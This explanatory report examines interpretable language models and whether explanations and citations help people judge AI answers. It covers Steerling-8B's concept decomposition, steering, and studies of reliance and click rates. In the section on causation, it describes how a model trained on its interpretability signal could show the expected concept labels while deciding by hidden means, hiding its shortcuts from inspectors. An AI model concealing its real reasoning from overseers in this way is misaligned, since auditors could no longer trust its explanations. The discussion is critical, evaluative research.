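Atlas labels whole chunks, so the labels don't show which word in a chunk expresses a concept. Training therefore combines the concept's activations across the chunk into the probability that it appears at least once. If the activations are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at three positions, that probability is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.73$, and training moves it towards 1 or 0 according to the label. The discovered concepts are trained to capture what the labelled ones leave out, with a penalty for overlapping with them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some of these discovered concepts, including one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters.

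The score for a token $y$ is $\bar{h} \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is that token's list of output weights. This dot product multiplies each number in $\bar{h}$ by the matching number in $W_y$ and adds the results. The operation is linear, so scoring the parts of $\bar{h}$ separately and adding the scores gives the same total as scoring the whole. Supervised concept $i$ contributes $k_i (K_i \cdot W_y)$ to that total.

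Suppose the bank's assistant had this design and an activation of only two numbers, $h = (3, 2)$. The output weights are $(1, 0.5)$ for "refuse" and $(-0.5, 1)$ for "approve". The concept "heavy debt" has the numbers $(2, 0)$ and an activation of 0.9, so it supplies $(1.8, 0)$. With two more concepts, the sum might look like this:

| Part | Share of $h$ | Score for "refuse" | Score for "approve" | Difference |
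|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt (supervised) | (1.8, 0) | 1.80 | −0.90 | 2.70 |
| Banking (supervised) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A discovered concept | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

The assistant scores "refuse" 3.5 higher than "approve", and heavy debt accounts for 2.7 of that difference. The last column is the most useful for explaining a choice. For example, banking adds 0.8 to the score for "refuse" but nearly as much to the score for "approve", so it has little effect on the choice.

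### How much does "exact" promise?

This breakdown is arithmetically exact, as Guide Labs says, but it would be exact for any list of concepts, including a bad one, because the residual always makes up the difference. If training had given "heavy debt" the numbers $(0, 1)$, the concept would contribute only 0.45 to "refuse", the residual's contribution would rise to 2.0, and the total would still be 4.

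Because the residual $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever is left over, $\bar{h}$ always equals $h$. In ordinary use, an engineer could therefore remove the whole concept module without changing any answer. The module shaped the model during training, when parts of the residual were randomly dropped to make the model rely on concepts. After training, it serves more to measure concepts than to restrict the information that passes through.

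That is weaker than the original plan. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design whose equation had no residual, so that "every prediction must go through concepts". Guide Labs later tried training a model with about 1.5 billion weights without a residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the company kept the residual.

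So the size of the residual matters. In the version of Steerling that follows instructions, concepts account for 89% of the scores by Guide Labs' measure and the residual for 11%. That is a small residual, but the 89% includes the discovered concepts, which had no agreed meaning before training. The measure also doesn't account for contributions that cancel. If the supervised concepts added 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the measure would attribute 91% of the score to concepts, even though all of it came from the residual.

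Even a perfect breakdown would cover only the last step, because Steerling's 32 layers determine which concepts should be active before the sum begins. If a postcode made the assistant treat an applicant as heavily indebted, the table would correctly show that heavy debt led to the refusal, but it wouldn't show the postcode. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, describing its guarantee as limited to particular questions about the output and not as a claim to have explained every neuron.

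### What a Clarity user sees

Plant and Guo demonstrate Clarity, the chatbot that runs on Steerling, with a user's question about the fauna of Africa. A panel beside the answer shows the most common concepts in the conversation, with wildlife prominent among them. Clicking a chunk of the answer shows the concepts behind it and similar training text.

The label "wildlife" fits an answer about African animals, but it doesn't explain any particular claim. If Clarity falsely wrote that wild tigers live in Kenya, the panel would presumably show "wildlife", as it would for a true sentence about lions. Guide Labs acknowledges that its concepts mostly describe what a passage is about, and Atlas had no reason to produce one such as "debts exceed the limit in clause 4.2". A loan officer who saw "personal debt" beside a refusal would learn little, because an approval of the same file would probably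 show it too.

A concept is more informative if the user can see which words in the prompt activated it. Ismail and colleagues describe a way to estimate this by moving a word in the prompt from a mask to its real value in small steps and adding up the effect on a concept, or on the score of a word in the answer. Steerling is trained to fill in masked tokens, so it has learned to treat a mask as missing information. The result is an estimate, whereas the sum at the output is exact, but it could show that "heavy debt" depended partly on a postcode.

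In June 2026, Plant and Guo promised that Clarity would "in the coming months" get input attribution, which links an answer to the prompt. The technical paper demonstrated the method in August. By 25 November, no headline on Guide Labs' blog had announced it as a Clarity feature. There is no public sign that it has shipped, though the company may have added it without an announcement.

### Turning concepts up and down

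Clarity's most unusual control is a button that steers the model's answer. In the demonstration, the user searches for "marine", picks the concept "Marine Sea Life" and amplifies it, which changes an answer about African fauna into one about fish. A panel shows the original and steered answers side by side.

To amplify a concept, the software adds the concept's numbers to the model's activations at positions in the answer that are still blank. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that leaving filled positions unchanged helps keep the text readable. To suppress a concept, the software subtracts those numbers and also lowers the scores of words associated with the concept. When lowering scores in one test, plain subtraction of a concept for academic publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, so the software now only lowers scores.

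Guide Labs tested amplification on 72 random concepts. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Version of Steerling | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
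| After main training | Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training | Concept amplified | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training | Concept amplified | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Amplifying a concept expressed it more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but made the writing worse. In the first version, about a third of the concepts never became active at any amplification strength. The further training, which included four short phases that taught the model to respond to steering, raised the combined score to roughly what plain prompting had achieved before. A user who only wants more text about a topic, such as fish, can therefore ask for it instead.

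Plant and Guo argue that suppression is the more useful half, because a prompt can't reliably keep a subject out of the output. When they ask Clarity to describe a computer scientist, it describes a man. After they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description is gender-neutral, and they say this should give people more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. The example shows only that the wording changed, and a model that avoids gendered words could still rank women lower. To check for this, an employer would have to run the intervention test on the applicants' gender while the concept was suppressed.

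### Do the concepts cause the answers?

Soon after the release, a critic on the forum site GreaterWrong raised a more basic worry that the model might learn to activate the right labels but make its decisions some other way, much as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to hide its shortcuts. The risk arises because Guide Labs trains the model on the same signal that people later use to inspect it, a practice safety researchers have nicknamed "The Most Forbidden Technique".

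Guide Labs acknowledges a version of this problem, which it calls concept leakage. In its example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The breakdown would correctly show how much that concept added to a score, but the label would still mislead the reader.

Guide Labs' best evidence against leakage is that the words each concept promotes tend to match the concept's label. A language model rated the match at 3.8 out of 5, although training never directly rewarded it. In an early experiment, the rating stalled at about 2.6 when the model being trained had to rely entirely on its own guesses about which concepts were present, but reached about 3.7 when training kept substituting the correct labels half the time. So concepts can drift from their labels during training, and Guide Labs' method partly prevents this.

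But this test wouldn't catch the sports example. "Sports" could promote all the right words, such as "match" and "goal", and also respond to an applicant's gender. An average of 3.8 also doesn't rule out a few thousand poor matches among 33,700 concepts.

Steering gives stronger evidence of causation because it involves changing the model and observing the result. It also worked for most concepts before Guide Labs trained the model to respond to it, which is evidence against the critic's suspicion that the concepts have no effect at all. Steering shows that adding a concept can change the subject of an answer, but not whether the concept caused an answer produced without steering. Adding numbers that favour the words "whale" and "reef" will tend to produce text about the sea, regardless of how those numbers usually affect the model's answers.

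An auditing game like Anthropic's would be a better experiment. Guide Labs could train a copy of Steerling to refuse loans in certain postcodes, see whether auditors could find the cause using the concept panel, then suppress the concept they blamed and count the refusals. None of the tests in Guide Labs' paper works like this, so the critic's worry is still unresolved for the cases that matter to a bank.

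### What the design costs in capability

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of about the same size. The figures are average scores on two sets of tests, covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Base version | Version that follows instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | Not given |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
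| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. At the release, the company said comparable models had used 2 to 7 times as much data, and it estimates in its paper that the rivals in this table used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It correctly describes the base version as within about 10% of the rivals' average. The instruction-following version, which Clarity runs on, is 26% below its rivals' average.

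Some of this gap comes from two mistakes that Guide Labs says it made in the main training run, not from making the concepts readable. It masked too much of the text in the later stages, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to about a quarter below its best. It also included too little mathematics and code. Further training repaired much of the damage, raising the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14% to 44%.

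Isolating how much the concepts worsen text prediction requires training the same model with and without them, which Guide Labs did only for models smaller than Steerling. It concludes that the concepts make prediction worse by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. That is plausible, because the concept module makes up about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights and only 4% in Steerling. The curves fitted to these experiments are less convincing, because they imply that with unlimited computing power, models with concepts would predict text better than those without. Guide Labs suspects that the smallest models, overloaded with concepts, make the trend look too steep. Steerling itself performed slightly worse than the fit predicted.

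Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further and says that larger models of this kind separate their concepts more cleanly. The evidence for Steerling is mixed. Guide Labs measured the overlap between Steerling's supervised and discovered concepts, where lower is better. One fit to the small models predicted 2.2 and another predicted 0.6, and the measured value was 1.5. The overlap rose to 2.9 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, and this is the version users get.

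### Making the connections readable

Steerling's concepts leave the earlier layers unexplained. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tried to make such layers readable by training small models with nearly all of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a person can follow the path from input to output. In one task, a model has to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the text.

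This explains how the model reached its output, which Steerling's list of topics doesn't. But OpenAI didn't label anything in advance, so researchers still had to work out what each neuron did. A sparse model also needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a normal model of equal ability. OpenAI's sparse models were tiny and too weak to make a sensible loan decision, so nobody could trace one in them.

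Neither approach has produced a model close to the leading ones in ability. The other models in Guide Labs' comparison date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far behind GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The version of Steerling that follows instructions scores 45% on MMLU, where OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. It scores 29.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Guide Labs calculates that its concepts would take up less than 1% of a leading model's weights, but nobody has yet built such a model to find out how much the concepts would reduce its ability.

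## Do explanations help people judge answers?

An explanation helps readers if it leads them to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance. In experiments, explanations often make people more willing to agree with an AI whether or not it is right. Links to sources have helped somewhat more, but most people don't open them.

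### More trust, same decisions

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from the bank's assistant, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The officer can only accept or reverse each one. All the numbers are invented:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's trust in the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Recommendations accepted | 62 | 82 |
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 70 | 50 | 60 |
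| Wrong recommendations reversed, out of 30 | 18 | 8 |
| Right decisions in total | 68 | 68 |

When the assistant explains its recommendations, the officer trusts it more and agrees with it more often. The officer accepts ten more good recommendations but also ten more bad ones, so the number of right decisions doesn't increase.

The number of right decisions can also rise while the officer gets worse at catching mistakes. If the assistant were right 90 times in 100 and the officer accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, explanations would increase the officer's right decisions from about 70 to about 80 in 100. But the officer would catch only 27% of the assistant's mistakes instead of 60%.

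Researchers therefore measure the two kinds of reliance separately. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, both of which would ideally be 100%. The first is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's answer when it is right. The second is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

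### Explanations and sources compared

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with two possible answers. One asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses included a paragraph of explanation, some had three links, some had both and some had neither. The last column averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers:

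| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but people with sources still did only slightly better than chance. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, so these results may not apply to easier ones. The links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which chatbots don't always provide.

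The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, so these explanations were post-rationalisations. Participants rated how well they justified the answer at 5.51 out of 7, almost the same as the 5.52 for explanations of right answers. Participants evidently couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones on questions they knew little about.

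Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still agreed with these responses 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain the difference.

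### Trust in random citations

Citations can also make an answer more convincing to people who don't read the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The software found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so the chatbot could not have used them to write it. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions.

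Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations.

The paper concludes that even random citations increase trust, but its evidence for this is weak. Its only direct comparison of random citations with no citations is for answers whose citations people had checked, and it found no significant difference. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The increase from relevant citations is better supported but small, and the study didn't measure whether the answers deserved more trust.

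### Doctors who read the citations

Chanda and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on professionals. They asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA along with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could change their own.

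Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Both reliance rates were about 64%, but they varied greatly with whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after being wrong | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
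| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Reading the passages seems to have kept physicians from being misled when the passages plainly didn't support the answer. But when a passage appeared to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a right one. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question.

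The 92% and 35% come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which passages seemed supportive. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found a wrong answer tempting may have been more likely to see support for it. The study had no group without citations. It therefore can't show that the citations caused physicians to change their minds, or how much of the overall improvement came from simply thinking again.

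### Passages in the same window

People might check the evidence more if they didn't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of design in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from an AI that gave a verdict and stated its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to see two passages of evidence in the same window. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty that described where the evidence agreed or conflicted, and a third got neither explanation. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

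They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The explanations made no significant difference:

| Group | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Overall, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim. The share was 83% in the group without explanations, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them, which suggests that some people read an explanation instead of the evidence.

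Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This is plausible, but every group had the passages, so the experiment can't confirm it. Participants also knew they were assessing the AI, and had up to five minutes for each claim. People with a question of their own may be less patient.

### How often do people open the links?

Outside experiments, people rarely open cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. When a results page had one of Google's AI summaries, people clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits. The researchers tracked only the first three sources, so they may have missed a few clicks. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits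 to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

An experiment suggests that AI summaries themselves reduce clicks, though the questions that produce summaries may also differ from those that don't. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the US and used a browser extension to hide the summaries from some of them for two weeks. Hiding a summary raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. The people whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches.

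Click rates are somewhat higher for chatbots, but still low. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on American desktop computers led to a visit to another website. Many of the ChatGPT sessions involved no web search, so there may have been no links to open. In the user study *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked about 12% of the time with ChatGPT, the highest rate of any chatbot tested. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened at least one link in 26% of the tasks that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any.

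Why people visit a site matters too. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when The Washington Post tested AI answers in its own search, the share of searches that led readers to open a cited article was 14% higher than in a group without AI answers. People searching a newspaper's website have usually come to read articles, so they weren't necessarily checking the answers.

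Some people check an answer by asking the chatbot about it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it. But asking "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same model. The records don't show whether anyone opened a source.

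These figures are a poor guide to how often lawyers and doctors open links at work, which none of these studies measures. Someone looking up a film's release date loses little if the answer is wrong, while a lawyer who cites an invented case can face sanctions, so professionals have more reason to check. They also know more about what a good source should say, which gives them a better chance of spotting a mistake. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to assess every passage, so their results show how well doctors judge citations, not how often they would choose to read them.

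### When checking is worth the effort

Biswas and Lin cite research suggesting that people check according to the cost, the benefit and what is at stake. In a simple model, checking an answer is worthwhile if

$$c < e \times d \times L$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking, $e$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, and $L$ is the loss the check would prevent. Suppose 5% of the assistant's recommendations are wrong, a check catches 80% of mistakes, and a mistake costs the bank four hours of work. A check is then worth up to $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 240$ minutes, or about ten minutes.

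Checking must also take less effort than redoing the task. An officer can check a debt ratio against clause 4.2 in seconds. If understanding an explanation takes as long as assessing the whole file, the explanation saves the officer no time.

The value of $d$ depends on whether mistakes are visible and whether the reader knows enough to recognise them. Anyone can compare Theta's two population figures, but it takes training to see that a passage about the right drug doesn't justify a particular treatment, and even the physicians often missed this.

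Some mistakes don't show up in the explanation. If the postcode changed the assistant's decision but the explanation mentions only the debts, $d$ is zero however carefully the officer reads.

### Which designs have been tested?

Showing the exact passage beside the answer has the best support so far. People in Warren and colleagues' study often read the passages, which suggests that this layout encourages checking, but the study had no comparison group that had to follow links. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a similar idea in a data-analysis chatbot whose citations open a floating window with the steps and results behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, the citations made right claims seem more accurate and wrong ones less accurate. Compared with showing the computer code, they made wrong claims seem less accurate, but there was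 no evidence that they made right claims seem more accurate. These experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not the decisions they made afterwards.

Marking doubtful parts of an answer has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. Presumably the marks also made some people doubt right answers. Both designs mark the model's uncertainty, but a model can be confident about a claim that isn't in its sources, so these studies don't show whether marking unsupported claims would help.

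Warren and colleagues tested explanations that show where sources disagree, but these didn't significantly change reliance. Some participants found them confusing, and at least one explanation was misleading. It treated the words "never generate" as support for the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it, but the words came from a sentence denying that a professor had said this. Quoting the conflicting passages in full might work better. Kim and colleagues recommend highlighting contradictions within an answer, but they didn't test a design that does so.

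Chanda and colleagues propose telling readers whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject, warning them when the search found little, and requiring them to make a specific check before changing their minds. They haven't tested any of these proposals. A bank could also have its officers record their own decision before they see the assistant's. The physicians recorded theirs first, but still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one.
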